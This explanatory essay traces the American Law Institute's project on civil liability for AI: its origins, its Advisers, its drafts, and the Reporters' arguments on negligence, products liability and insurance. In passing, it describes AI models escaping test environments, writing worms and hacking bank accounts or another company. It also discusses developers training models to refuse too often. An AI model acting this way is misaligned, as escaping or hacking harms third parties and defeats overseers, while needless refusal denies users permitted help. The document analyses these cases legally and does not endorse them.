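# The American Law Institute's Principles of Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence

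## How the project began and what it set out to do, 2022 to October 2024

The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* is a project to work out, from existing tort law, who should pay when an AI system injures someone or damages property. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. The American Law Institute (ALI) is a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and legal scholars. It has no power to make law, but American courts often follow what it publishes. Its governing Council approved the project in October 2024. Mark Geistfeld of New York University drafts the text as Reporter, with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale as Associate Reporter.

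As of early December 2026, the two are still drafting. ALI's project page shows no approved draft, and only ALI members and project participants can open the documents. Outsiders have to rely on ALI's announcements, Geistfeld's public comments about the drafts, and articles he and Ramakrishnan have published under their own names. The articles do not state ALI's position, as ALI warns on the blog where it collects them, The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

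### Tort law in outline

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The most common claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements that the injured person (the plaintiff) must prove: a duty, a breach of that duty, an injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury.

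Suppose a driver feels the brake pedal going soft for a week but keeps driving. The brakes then fail at a crossing, and the car hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. Drivers owe pedestrians a duty of reasonable care, and this driver breached it. The broken leg is the injury. The pedestrian can easily prove causation here. She must show that she would not have been hurt but for the driver's carelessness, and that the connection is close enough for the law to count, which usually means that the driver could reasonably have anticipated this kind of harm.

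Now suppose the brakes failed without warning. The driver wasn't careless, so the pedestrian sues the manufacturer. To prove negligence, she would have to show what the company did wrong, perhaps skipping an inspection or ignoring a test result, and the evidence is in the company's own files. Under products liability, she has to prove that a commercial seller sold the car, that it was defective at the time, and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. Under one common test, the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, as brakes that fail without warning surely are. Courts justify not requiring proof of carelessness partly by reasoning that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can.

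Products liability is thus a form of strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, though not a pure one. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a mix of standards, some strict and some close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state. A purer strict rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, but courts rarely add new activities to this category. Some tort scholars would go further and apply strict enterprise liability to AI, making a business pay for all the harm its activity causes. Under that rule, a carmaker would owe the pedestrian compensation even if the brakes had been perfect.

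### How ALI makes a text

William Howard Taft, then Chief Justice and formerly President, and Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, were among those who founded ALI in 1923. *Principles and Restatements*, a notice from the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, says the founders thought American law was too uncertain and too complex. Their remedy was the Restatement, which gathers the common law on a subject into numbered rules with comments.

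The American Law Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that Restatements are for courts and set out the law as it is now or as a judge could properly declare it. Principles are mainly for legislatures, agencies and private bodies, though ALI may also address them to courts when an area is too new to have much settled law. AI is such an area, and Geistfeld is writing the AI Principles in the format of a Restatement, with black-letter rules, comments and notes, so the two forms will look much alike here. In a May 2026 interview for a law firm's podcast, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, he said the difference will show in the Reporter's notes, where the drafters will reason their way to a conclusion that a Restatement would base on decided cases.

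The American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle* describes the steps a draft goes through before it counts as ALI's view. The Reporters first write a Preliminary Draft. They receive criticism from the Advisers, whom ALI appoints for their knowledge or particular vantage point, and from the Members Consultative Group, which any interested ALI member may join. The Advisers on this project include lawyers from the leading AI companies. The Reporters then revise the draft and send a Council Draft to the Council, which can return it or pass it on to the membership as a Tentative Draft. The whole membership debates the Tentative Draft and votes on it at an Annual Meeting. Members can approve part of a draft and send the rest back.

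Only that last vote turns a draft into a statement of ALI's position, which lawyers may then cite in court. ALI asks people not to cite Preliminary and Council Drafts. But Geistfeld said in the interview that he expects the project to take "easily a decade" and to have influence much sooner, because courts "will cite preliminary drafts and things like that." He probably meant Tentative Drafts, which ALI makes public after the Annual Meeting. If so, the project can influence judges only after a first vote of the members, though it can influence the lawyers who attend the meetings before then.

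### Section 402A, and the charge of advocacy

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts best shows why the work of the American Law Institute (ALI), a private organization of lawyers, matters. *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* recounts that before the 1960s, someone hurt by a defective product had two poor options. A warranty claim under contract law yielded only repair or replacement of the product, and a negligence claim often failed for lack of proof. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, became the first court to recognize strict liability in tort for defective products. ALI adopted the principle in section 402A in 1964 and published the section the following year. The State Bar of Wisconsin credits *Greenman* with starting the revolution that followed.

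Section 402A bound nobody. A state's courts or legislature had to choose it, and most of them did, in one version or another, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*. The change mattered to injured people: the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) names strict liability as the main legal development that made it substantially easier for them to recover. Geistfeld measures the effect in pages. Section 402A took up about 14 of them, he told Consumer Finance Monitor, and when ALI came back to the subject in the 1990s the case law had grown so much that the new Restatement ran to more than 300. That later volume, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* on products liability, supersedes section 402A as far as ALI is concerned. (Geistfeld now argues that lawyers have misunderstood what the old section was for.)

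The episode should be treated with care as a precedent, because the AI project has no court decision comparable to *Greenman* to work from. ALI took strict products liability from that decision, by a leading state court, and restated it in a short form that judges elsewhere could adopt in a sentence.

Some people think ALI already goes too far in this direction. *New ATRA Report*, a 2022 press release from the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for limits on civil lawsuits, accused ALI of turning into a "stealth" advocacy organization. The association gave several examples, none of which concerned AI. It objected to a planned Restatement of consumer contracts, which it said created a separate body of contract law. It also objected to a draft provision endorsing medical monitoring, a remedy that only a minority of states allow, and to a proposed rule of "innovator liability"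 that most states do not follow. Its oldest complaint was about a 2010 Restatement that took a broad view of trespass law and that twenty-five states passed legislation to reject.

The association has an obvious interest, since the proposals it attacked would mostly have helped plaintiffs. But whatever one thinks of the source, the trespass episode shows that ALI can misjudge how far its readers will follow it, and that legislatures can and do overrule it when that happens. The complaint probably applies more strongly to a set of Principles for AI than to a Restatement, because there are so few cases to constrain the drafters.

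Geistfeld says he and Ramakrishnan are working out what current doctrine, adapted to a new technology, would require, rather than writing the rules they would like to see. He argued on practical grounds that a scheme made up from nothing would be too contentious to get through ALI's own membership, and that courts would have no reason to defer to it because ALI's expertise lies only in drawing sound conclusions from legal materials. They are working from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a multi-volume work that he called "just about final" in May 2026.

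This is a fair answer to the charge of free invention, but not a complete one, because adapting a rule still involves choices, and in places the Third Restatement has no rule to adapt. Geistfeld himself pointed out that its products volume has no black-letter rule on software. The drafters of the 1990s found too little case law and left the courts to decide whether software is a product or a service. Answering that question for AI means extending the law by analogy, and two competent lawyers may do so differently.

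### From Palo Alto to a proposal

Geistfeld traces the project to the fall after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when he remembers everyone trading estimates of the probability that AI would doom humanity. By his account, RAND, a policy research organization, and the "Carnegie Foundation" worried that AI companies were not taking safety seriously enough. The companies seemed to assume that no legal framework would apply to them until Congress passed a statute. So the two organizations held a conference in Palo Alto with many industry insiders and a few tort scholars, including Geistfeld. The scholars were there to tell the companies, "you're subject to tort liability right now."

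The Carnegie body was almost certainly the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Menaster (2024), in *Foundation Model Convening*, summarized a meeting on AI that RAND and the Endowment hosted on November 10–12, 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on broad data, on which others build applications. The agenda included legal liability, cybersecurity, threat assessment and international governance. This was probably Geistfeld's conference, because the hosts, season and subject all fit, but the match is not proven because RAND's notice of the meeting gives no location.

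Geistfeld told an interviewer that the experts had gathered for a conference about making AI safe, not to launch a liability project, and that liability was one panel among many. He said the discussion led people in the industry to recognize that companies would welcome a more precise account of what the law required of them. He then developed a proposal for ALI "along with some people in the industry and Carnegie."

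This account is one participant's recollection two and a half years later, and he did not name the people from industry. If it is accurate, industry's early involvement had both advantages and drawbacks. Companies that asked for clearer rules are more likely to follow them, and they know things about building models that torts professors generally don't. But they are also the most likely defendants, and they contributed to the proposal before ALI had appointed anyone.

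Geistfeld came to the subject through self-driving cars. He is a law professor with a doctorate in economics, and NYU Law's *Mark Geistfeld named as Reporter for ALI's new Principles of the Law* lists insurance among his main teaching areas. In 2017 he published an article in the *California Law Review* on liability and insurance for autonomous vehicles, and he later advised the European Commission on American AI regulation while it was preparing the EU's AI Act. He found that existing doctrine could handle the crash of a driverless car, but that applying it felt like "taking a final exam" in everything he knew about products liability.

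In May 2024, before he had any role in the project, Ramakrishnan took a similar view in an essay for the online magazine *Lawfare*, written with van der Merwe and other co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research group. They argued that tort law already applies to the companies building the most capable models, because everyone owes a general duty of care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. They described three hypothetical cases in which they thought the developer would plausibly be liable for negligence. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. In the second, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the third, a company releases a model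 without proper safeguards and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

They acknowledged tort law's weak points. A victim of theft may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. A company cannot pay damages greater than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a catastrophe. Cases take years and most settle, so courts get few chances to develop the law. If forced to choose between regulation and tort law for governing frontier AI, they wrote, "we should probably choose the former." They also conceded that nobody knew how courts would define a developer's duty of care, or when a developer would be liable for a stranger's misuse of its model.

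Ramakrishnan also co-wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 65-page guide from the same year for AI developers, policymakers and other readers without legal training. It covers negligence, products liability, abnormally dangerous activities, public nuisance and the defenses a company might raise under the First Amendment. He and his co-authors found that developers face considerable exposure to liability, especially if they skip rigorous safety procedures, and that careful developers can reduce it. This is close to the message the tort scholars had taken to Palo Alto. In the later *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the common law of torts to be the main way AI is governed until regulation grows stronger.

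### The launch of October 2024

ALI announced the project on October 22, 2024, in *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Geistfeld explained that the project would produce Principles rather than a Restatement because courts had heard too few cases about chatbots and other generative AI for a restatement to be useful. He added that state legislatures, Congress and federal regulators were also working on AI and could use a set of principles grounded in the common law. ALI's Director, Diane P. Wood, said the text could guide decisions where no legislation applied and help to avoid conflicts between federal and state law.

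The project covers physical harm, which ALI defines as bodily injury and property damage, so it includes a patient's death after an AI system misreads a scan. ALI left copyright infringement, defamation and privacy, which raise separate doctrinal questions, to other Restatement projects. A chatbot's false claim that a man is a criminal therefore falls outside the project. Purely financial loss, such as a saver's loss from an AI system's bad advice, seems to fall outside it too. ALI said it would consider later whether to take a more comprehensive approach.

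This boundary makes sense for a body with several other drafts in progress, but it left the drafters with even less case law on the remaining harms than the small total suggested, which the announcement does not mention. The early cases that Geistfeld mentioned were largely about copyright and privacy, two of the subjects that ALI had just set aside.

Geistfeld also listed the features of AI that he expected to cause trouble for existing doctrine. Many AI systems are general-purpose and can be used across a wide range of industries. Unlike a car's brakes, which have one purpose, the same model may draft a letter in one office and help set a drug dose in another, and a level of safety that is reasonable for the first use may be reckless for the second. Many AI systems are also opaque. An engineer can find the crack in a brake line, but "black box" decision-making may leave a plaintiff unable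 to see what fault in an AI system led to a bad result.

A court may also have to divide responsibility among several companies in a supply chain, since one may train the foundation model, another adapt it and a third sell the finished service. Open-source code complicates the division further, because people the original developer has never met can change it. The last difficulty is autonomy. Unlike brakes, an autonomous system chooses its route to a goal, so it may cause harm in a way that nobody planned, as in the *Lawfare* example of the hacked bank accounts. The plaintiff must then persuade a court that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

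ALI gave no answers to these problems in October 2024. Geistfeld was still the only person assigned to draft them, and he and ALI would next look for Associate Reporters and Advisers.

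## The advisers and the first drafts, 2025 to 2026

By mid-2026 Ramakrishnan had joined as Associate Reporter and ALI had recruited its Advisers. ALI's project page appears to list 49 of them. In his May 2026 interview with Consumer Finance Monitor, Geistfeld said "about 60 people, let's say." He was estimating, and may have counted others who come to the meetings.

Six of the 49 Advisers work for companies that build frontier models: Che Chang of OpenAI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Rebecca Jacobs of Anthropic, Thomas Lue of Google DeepMind, Andy Song of Google and Rob Keele of xAI. Apple and Salesforce have one each. ALI lists eight as current or retired judges, including three from federal courts of appeals and two from the supreme courts of Colorado and Missouri. Seventeen are academics, mostly American professors of tort or technology law, with one each from Oxford, Berlin and Vienna.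 Three come from firms that usually represent plaintiffs and five from firms that mostly act for businesses. The other eight include people from RAND, the consumer goods company Mondelez and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

The same 49 people were on the list in July 2026, but two have since changed jobs. Harold Kim has left the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for the accounting firm KPMG. Cuéllar was then at the Carnegie Endowment, which Geistfeld says helped develop the proposal for the project. He is now at Anthropic, so the Advisers include one more person from a frontier developer, although ALI appointed no one new.

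The more than 200 other people listed are probably the Members Consultative Group. They include lawyers at Google and Amazon, at plaintiffs' firms such as Lieff Cabraser, and at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, which defends manufacturers. The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, each have a lawyer in the group.

### Whether the companies have too much say

The companies probably have more influence than their share of the Advisers suggests, which is six of 49, or about one in eight. The first phase of the project deals with the liability of commercial providers, so these six are commenting on rules that may apply to their own employers. They also know how companies build and test models, which most judges and torts professors have to learn from others. Song explained recent advances in AI to the members at ALI's 2025 Annual Meeting, according to The ALI Adviser.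 Still, the six don't appear to control the project, since Advisers have no vote in that role, and the Council and then the members decide what ALI adopts.

The interviewer asked Geistfeld whether the Advisers and the consultative group represented all the interested parties. He answered that ALI was very aware of the need for balance because a one-sided text "just diminishes the effectiveness out there in the world." He granted that the group would never be as representative as it could be, but called it "highly representative." In *ALI's Path Forward*, a letter to members, Wood (2025) made a similar case for ALI as a whole: "We are not an advocacy organization; we are a convener."

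ALI has a motive to be balanced, as Geistfeld argues, because courts can ignore its work. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether it has succeeded. They would need to know which changes the companies asked for and which they got, but only ALI members and project participants can read the comments on the drafts.

The leaders of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property (2026) wrote to Wood in February that over a third of the participants in ALI's recent Restatement on copyright had resigned in May 2025, just before ALI approved the final sections. Those who resigned had also asked ALI to take their names off the finished text. There is no public sign of anything similar in the AI project.

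### The drafts so far

ALI has published its meeting dates and brief descriptions of what the Reporters presented there, but none of the text. The newsletter that carried Wood's letter lists a project meeting in Philadelphia on October 24, 2025, a year after the Council approved the project. The Advisers probably discussed Preliminary Draft No. 1 there.

The next meeting, on June 26, 2026, was scheduled for five hours on Zoom so that the Advisers and the Members Consultative Group could go through Preliminary Draft No. 2. The American Law Institute described the draft in its summer newsletter, which opens with *Strengthening the Institutions We Share* (Jefferson, 2026), a letter from its new President. The draft contained a table of contents for the project's first phase, five sections of Chapter 1, and three sections of Chapter 3. Chapter 1 was almost entirely new because the Reporters had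 rebuilt the project around "AI models and systems" in place of "computer algorithms." They had also extensively revised Chapter 3, on whether AI is a product or a service, to meet objections from the previous meeting.

ALI did not explain why it replaced the term "algorithms." One likely reason is that the term was too broad, since a spreadsheet also runs on algorithms. The newer terms also let the drafters distinguish a model from the system another company builds around it, which is important for assigning liability.

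No public record shows that a draft has reached the Council, which was due to meet on October 15 and 16, 2026. The American Law Institute scheduled the AI project's next meeting for October 30, again in Philadelphia, and said that participants would receive a Preliminary Draft, the stage before the Council. This suggests that the Council had not yet taken up the project, but Reporters can send finished sections to the Council while still drafting others. ALI's corporate governance project did roughly this in 2026, with a Preliminary Draft in March and a vote of the members on other sections in May.

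The members have not voted on any of the AI project either. It was not among the drafts they considered at the May 2026 Annual Meeting. They could vote at the next Annual Meeting, in Houston in May 2027, if the Council approved some sections first, perhaps at a winter session like the one described in *January 2026 Council Meeting Update* (Toboulidis, 2026). ALI has not announced such a plan, and it has not published an account of the October 30 meeting.

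Geistfeld gave his interview a few weeks before Preliminary Draft No. 2 was due, so the Reporters may have changed their minds since then about some of what he described.

### The opening principles

According to Geistfeld, the first principle is that the common law of torts applies to AI models and systems, two terms the Reporters define in that section. The next section puts a duty of reasonable care on anyone who "distributes, provides, or releases" a model or system. Later sections will cover issues such as how to prove causation.

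The first principle would be obvious to a torts professor, and is presumably there for AI companies that had assumed otherwise. The word "releases" in the next section may be more important, because it seems broad enough to cover a developer that posts a model online for anyone to download for free and has no dealings with its users.

Commercial distribution is the main concern, though, and the Reporters are addressing it first. They have left for "round two" cases in which someone uses an AI system and injures another person, and the responsibility is mainly the user's. A patient who wanted to sue a doctor for relying on a bad AI diagnosis would probably have to wait for that phase or rely on ordinary malpractice law.

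### Product or service

Geistfeld expects anyone who sues over a physical injury from AI to claim both negligence and products liability. The judge then has to decide whether the AI is a product. If it is a service, only the negligence claim survives.

Judges used to distinguish products from services easily, relying almost entirely on whether something was tangible. They treated things one can pick up as products and things like legal advice as services. Geistfeld recalled that New York's highest court had reason to define "product" only a few years ago, and realized that it had been deciding products cases for decades without a definition.

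The Reporters first had to work out why tangibility had mattered. Geistfeld argues that a manufacturer's safety decisions are "baked into" a physical product, so a court can evaluate the product separately from the manufacturer's conduct. If a ladder collapses, an engineer can test the broken rung without knowing anything about the people who made it, but a court can judge bad legal advice only by asking what a careful lawyer would have done. On this reasoning, an AI model could be a product even though it is intangible, because its developer's decisions are fixed in the finished model and other people can test how it performs.

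The question is much harder for information. Products liability depends on a defect, and Geistfeld asked what would make information defective. He said that truth, the obvious standard, is usually the wrong one. A novel's story is untrue, but that doesn't make the novel defective, and a weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain may have done the job well even if the day is dry.

Judges in the early social media cases got around this by separating content from delivery. They treated content as a service and applied negligence to complaints about it, but they treated the way the platform delivered it, which Geistfeld compared to the cover of a book, more like a product. A mother who says her son copied a dangerous stunt from a video is complaining about content, while one who says an endless feed kept her son awake until four every morning is complaining about delivery. The press described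 the verdicts against social media companies in the spring of 2026 as products liability verdicts, with the companies' algorithms as the defective products.

That approach does not work for AI, because information is all that a model produces. If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a drug, the harm comes from the words, even though the delivery worked properly. A court that followed the social media cases would treat the chatbot as a service, and would do the same in nearly every other case of injury from AI. That would largely rule out products liability for AI before anyone had considered whether it should apply.

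Geistfeld concluded that the project needs a theory of which kinds of information count as a product. He said the first attempt got a lukewarm reception because of problems with how the Reporters had drawn the line. They went "back to the drawing board," and he said the criticism had helped them find the ambiguity causing the trouble. By May he felt "pretty comfortable" with the new version. He said Europeans working on the same question were struggling with it too.

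He did not say where the new line falls. One guess is that it separates output that a person reads and weighs, such as a summary of a medical article, from output that a machine carries out directly, such as an instruction to an infusion pump. According to Jefferson's newsletter, Chapter 3 does not yet cover the substantive rules of products liability, including the definitions of defect, so even a plaintiff who persuaded a court that a model is a product could not learn from the draft what she had to prove.

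### Duties at each layer of the stack

Several companies may have helped build the same AI system, and the Reporters have to decide what each owes. Products liability law developed around a simple chain, in which one company supplies a part, another assembles the product, and the goods pass through a warehouse to a shop. Geistfeld said AI companies instead build in layers, which engineers call a system stack. The foundation model is at the bottom and runs everything above it. Other layers add guardrails, which block unsafe requests or answers, and scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and tasks.

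He argued that a company's duty of care should cover the precautions within its control, which depend on the layer it occupies. He warned against discussing "monitoring" or "curating data" in general terms, because different companies can do these things in different systems.

In an invented case, a company called Dermalight sells clinics a tool that examines photographs of moles and flags the ones a doctor should remove for testing. Dermalight built the tool by fine-tuning (further training) a large AI developer's foundation model on 50,000 labeled photographs. The tool classifies a dark-skinned patient's mole as harmless, but it is a melanoma, and it has spread by the time anyone finds out.

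Only the developer chose the original training data. If that data was badly skewed, Dermalight could not change it, so Geistfeld would hold the developer mainly responsible. But Dermalight chose the 50,000 photographs. If nearly all of them showed light skin, Dermalight breached a duty that arose at its own layer, and the developer may never have seen the pictures.

Geistfeld's reasoning suggests that filters belong to more than one layer, and he did not assign them to a single one. The developer can train or program the model to refuse requests that are dangerous in any setting, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. But it can't be expected to know when a photograph of a mole is too blurred to read. Dermalight can know that, so it could have made the tool decline to answer when the picture was poor or when the tool had data on too few similar patients.

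Monitoring would also fall mainly to Dermalight. Geistfeld said that where a developer only builds the model and others put it into commercial use, those in the upper layers are the ones able to monitor it. Dermalight can ask its clinics for test results and notice that the tool keeps missing cancers in one group of patients. This might change if the model ran on the developer's computers and the developer could see how Dermalight's customers were using it.

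He also distinguished between kinds of precaution. Choosing a model's architecture involves trade-offs between risk and usefulness, much like designing the frame of a car, and courts have experience with such choices from products liability. Monitoring is closer to ordinary human conduct, where someone who can notice a danger and address it should take reasonable care to do so.

This seems a sensible way to assign the duties, but it leaves two problems. First, both companies may have been careless, with skewed data at each layer, and knowing what each should have done doesn't determine how much of the damages each should pay. Geistfeld did not say how the Reporters will handle that. Second, a company could reduce its duties by giving up control. For example, a developer that lets anyone download its model can no longer monitor how people use it. A court could still ask whether releasing the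 model in that form was reasonable, and the duty of care on anyone who "releases" a model appears to allow that question.

### Foreseeability and causation

Geistfeld thinks the usual test of foreseeability still works for AI, even when a system does something nobody planned. The test depends on what a developer knows, or should know, about how the system generally performs. The developer does not have to predict the details of a particular accident, and its safety duties follow from the general categories of risk.

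Geistfeld himself used medical diagnosis as an example. If a company trains a model only on white men, he said, it can easily foresee that the model will do worse on everyone else. Dermalight would have a hard time arguing that nobody could have predicted its tool's mistake. Geistfeld acknowledged that models will also show emergent behavior that no one can foresee, and said the same is true of humans.

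Whether an error is foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court defines it. Any diagnostic tool might foreseeably misread a mole, but for almost none is it foreseeable that the tool will misread this type of mole, in this light, on a patient of this age. Courts have the same trouble in cases that don't involve AI, but there they can usually rely on common experience of how cars or ladders fail, and they have much less experience of how AI models fail.

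The Reporters had not worked on causation in depth by May 2026. Geistfeld's first thought was to compare AI with drugs, because models are probabilistic. A drug may cause a side effect in 3% of the people who take it, and doctors often cannot tell why it harmed one patient and not another. Courts face similar problems when a chemical raises the risk of cancer, or when a doctor delays chemotherapy and lowers the patient's chance of survival.

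Some invented figures show the difficulty. Suppose that Dermalight's tool misses 8 of every 100 melanomas in dark-skinned patients, and that with a reasonable set of photographs it would have missed only 3. Then the company's carelessness caused 5 of the 8 misses, though nobody knows which 5. Courts ordinarily ask whether carelessness was more likely than not the cause. For each patient the chance is 5 in 8, about 63%, so all 8 could win on this point. But if better photographs would have reduced the misses only from 8 to 5, the chance falls to 3 in 8, and all 8 patients would lose, including the 3 whom the company harmed. Each patient would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference, which is also a matter of probability.

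Geistfeld worries about rules that would defeat every claim in this way. He argued that if a company owes a duty of care but no injured person can ever prove causation, the company in practice owes no duty. He said a right without a remedy would also be a problem under several state constitutions. But he does not want to give plaintiffs a "free pass" just because their cases are hard to prove. He expects causation to be among the most contentious parts of the project.

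## Negligence or strict liability: what the two Reporters argue, 2026

Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan both wrote articles on AI liability in 2026 that give their own views, not ALI's position. Both oppose making AI companies pay for every injury their systems cause, but for different reasons, and they disagree about how useful products liability will be.

### The opacity argument

Many tort scholars want strict liability for AI because they think carelessness will be too hard to prove. Training produces a vast array of numbers that even the model's developer can't read as instructions. If a chatbot gives a patient a fatal answer, her family can't point to a line of code where an engineer went wrong. Proving a defect would be about as hard. These scholars would therefore require proof of neither carelessness nor a defect, and would impose strict enterprise liability on commercial suppliers of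 AI. As Geistfeld explains in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), they reason that a company will take reasonable precautions if it bears the full cost of injuries, and that its liability insurance will compensate the victims.

Geistfeld replies that a court can often compare what the system did with what a careful person would have done, without examining the model's inner workings. If a self-driving car runs a red light in clear weather, the jury doesn't need to know why the system failed to stop, because a careful driver would have stopped. He accepts that this comparison won't work in every case, and that the others may need a targeted form of strict liability.

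Ramakrishnan also thinks scholars have exaggerated the problem. In lawsuits over ordinary cars, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the fatality rate of the whole product line, and they can do the same for self-driving cars. Courts also decide cases about human error without knowing what happened in the person's brain.

But he doubts that human performance will remain a usable standard. If almost every competent doctor uses the same diagnostic model, the model's error rate becomes the profession's error rate, so the model can never fall below the standard. If a general-purpose assistant runs a house and burns it down, there is no human performance to compare it with, because no human does that job. He aims these objections at proposals to hold developers responsible for a model's own "negligence," much as an employer answers for an employee, but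 they are also a problem for Geistfeld's reply. The comparison probably works best for tasks like driving, which many people still do unaided.

### Paying twice for the same injury

Geistfeld's main objection to strict enterprise liability is that it makes customers pay for two insurance policies that cover the same injury. Many people already have health insurance that pays when they are hurt. If a company is liable for the injury, its liability insurer routinely pays for the same loss, and the company passes the cost of that insurance on in its prices.

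A negligence rule causes some of this duplication. Strict enterprise liability would cause far more, because the company would pay even for injuries that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability can leave people worse off even if it makes AI safer. They gain only if the extra safety is worth more to them than the cost of the extra insurance.

In a hypothetical example, a company sells subscriptions to a household AI assistant. Strict enterprise liability leads it to test the assistant more thoroughly, which lowers the expected cost of injuries by $10 per customer each year. But the yearly subscription price rises by $25 to pay for liability cover that duplicates the customers' own insurance, so each customer is $15 worse off. If the safety gain were $30, each would be $5 better off. The argument depends on the sizes of the safety gain and the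 price increase, and nobody can yet estimate either for AI with much confidence.

It also depends on who gets hurt. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot may never have bought anything from the company. If so, she gets the $10 of extra safety and pays none of the $25, so the stricter rule is better for her. Most people will buy some AI products and be bystanders to others, but buyers and bystanders are still far from being the same group.

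The duplication also disappears for losses that people's own insurance doesn't cover. Health insurance pays hospital bills but doesn't compensate for pain or replace the wages of someone who can't work for a year, and some people have no health insurance. The company's liability policy may be the only cover for these losses. Even for hospital bills the overlap can be smaller than it looks, because a health insurer can sometimes reclaim its money from the damages, although that also costs money. Geistfeld's argument is therefore strongest for the medical bills of insured customers, and weak for a disaster that mostly injures strangers.

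Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already cover some of this liability without mentioning AI, and Abraham and Sharkey expect specialized AI policies to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Geistfeld could still be right, because customers may be paying twice even if insurers are willing to sell the cover. Abraham and Sharkey also recommend analyzing each category of AI liability separately, which would help here because the amount of duplication must vary a great deal from one kind of injury to another.

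### The perfection tax

In July 2026 Geistfeld turned to a problem within products liability. Under the Restatement (Third), a manufacturer is strictly liable when its product malfunctions, meaning that the product departs from what the manufacturer evidently intended. This rule works well enough for physical goods. An airbag's specification lists the physical conditions that should trigger it, such as an impact above a certain force. If a passenger is hurt in a gentler crash and the airbag doesn't inflate, it has not malfunctioned, because it did what the manufacturer intended. The passenger then has to show that the design itself was defective.

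Developers typically write safety measures for AI differently, as outcomes to avoid, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content." The developer then intends safety itself, so every crash departs from that intention and is a malfunction under the Third Restatement's definition. The developer is strictly liable no matter how carefully it built the system, even if nobody could have prevented the accident. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalizes developers for adding measures that reduce harm.

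Geistfeld would solve the problem by going back to section 402A. Building on work by the scholar Michael Green, he argues that the section rested on a warranty in tort, separate from any contract, that a product will not malfunction in ways that frustrate consumers' expectations. Lawyers generally assume instead that ALI wrote it to deal with manufacturing defects. On Geistfeld's reading, a court would apply the consumer expectations test to the way the car performed. Consumers who have been adequately warned don't expect the car never to crash, so a crash alone would not make the company liable.

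This would get rid of the perfection tax, but much would depend on the warning. A company could warn its customers so broadly that almost nothing would surprise them, and judges would have to decide when such a warning was adequate. The pedestrian, again, has never read the warning. Consumers may also have no settled expectations about a product whose abilities change every few months.

### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

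Ramakrishnan is more concerned with harm that a developer causes without selling anything. Products liability covers only the sale or commercial distribution of a product, and he gives several examples of harm that it would miss. An employee steals a model that the developer stored carelessly and uses it to kill people. A company posts a model online for free, with no commercial motive, and the model leads a teenager to hurt himself. A developer uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent on message boards, where the model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother.

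The ordinary duty of reasonable care extends to all of these. There is a rough precedent for the theft, a 2008 decision in which Florida's highest court held that an organization that kept anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. As an actual case of harm from internal use, Ramakrishnan points to the OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in 2026 and hacked another company.

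These examples show the limits of products liability, but a general rule of strict liability would cover all of them too. He argues against such a rule because AI benefits people who don't pay the developer for those benefits. Suppose users ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take. The answer helps most of them, but a few use it to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay for every case of self-harm and earns nothing extra from the people it helped, it will train the model to refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable. The same reasoning applies to a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but incorrect diagnosis.

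In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposed rewarding such benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes, while leaving developers strictly liable for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a grant to the company doesn't change what it stands to lose from any particular answer. To do that, a government would have to subsidize specific answers in specific circumstances, which hardly seems practical. He seems right, at least for everyday questions about medicine or computer code. His argument is less persuasive for the decision whether to build a much more dangerous model, where the possible harm may be far greater than what users would lose from a more cautious chatbot.

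### His two reforms

Ramakrishnan calls his defense of negligence "qualified" because he thinks judges need to change the doctrine by widening the duty of care and letting juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction.

Negligence law protects people mainly against physical injury and property damage. It allows claims for purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. So if a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that cheats a customer, the customer generally has no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan compares this to a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and says clever-sounding things about the market. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice cannot sue the trader, and existing doctrine provides no way to distinguish that case from the fraudulent AI agent's.

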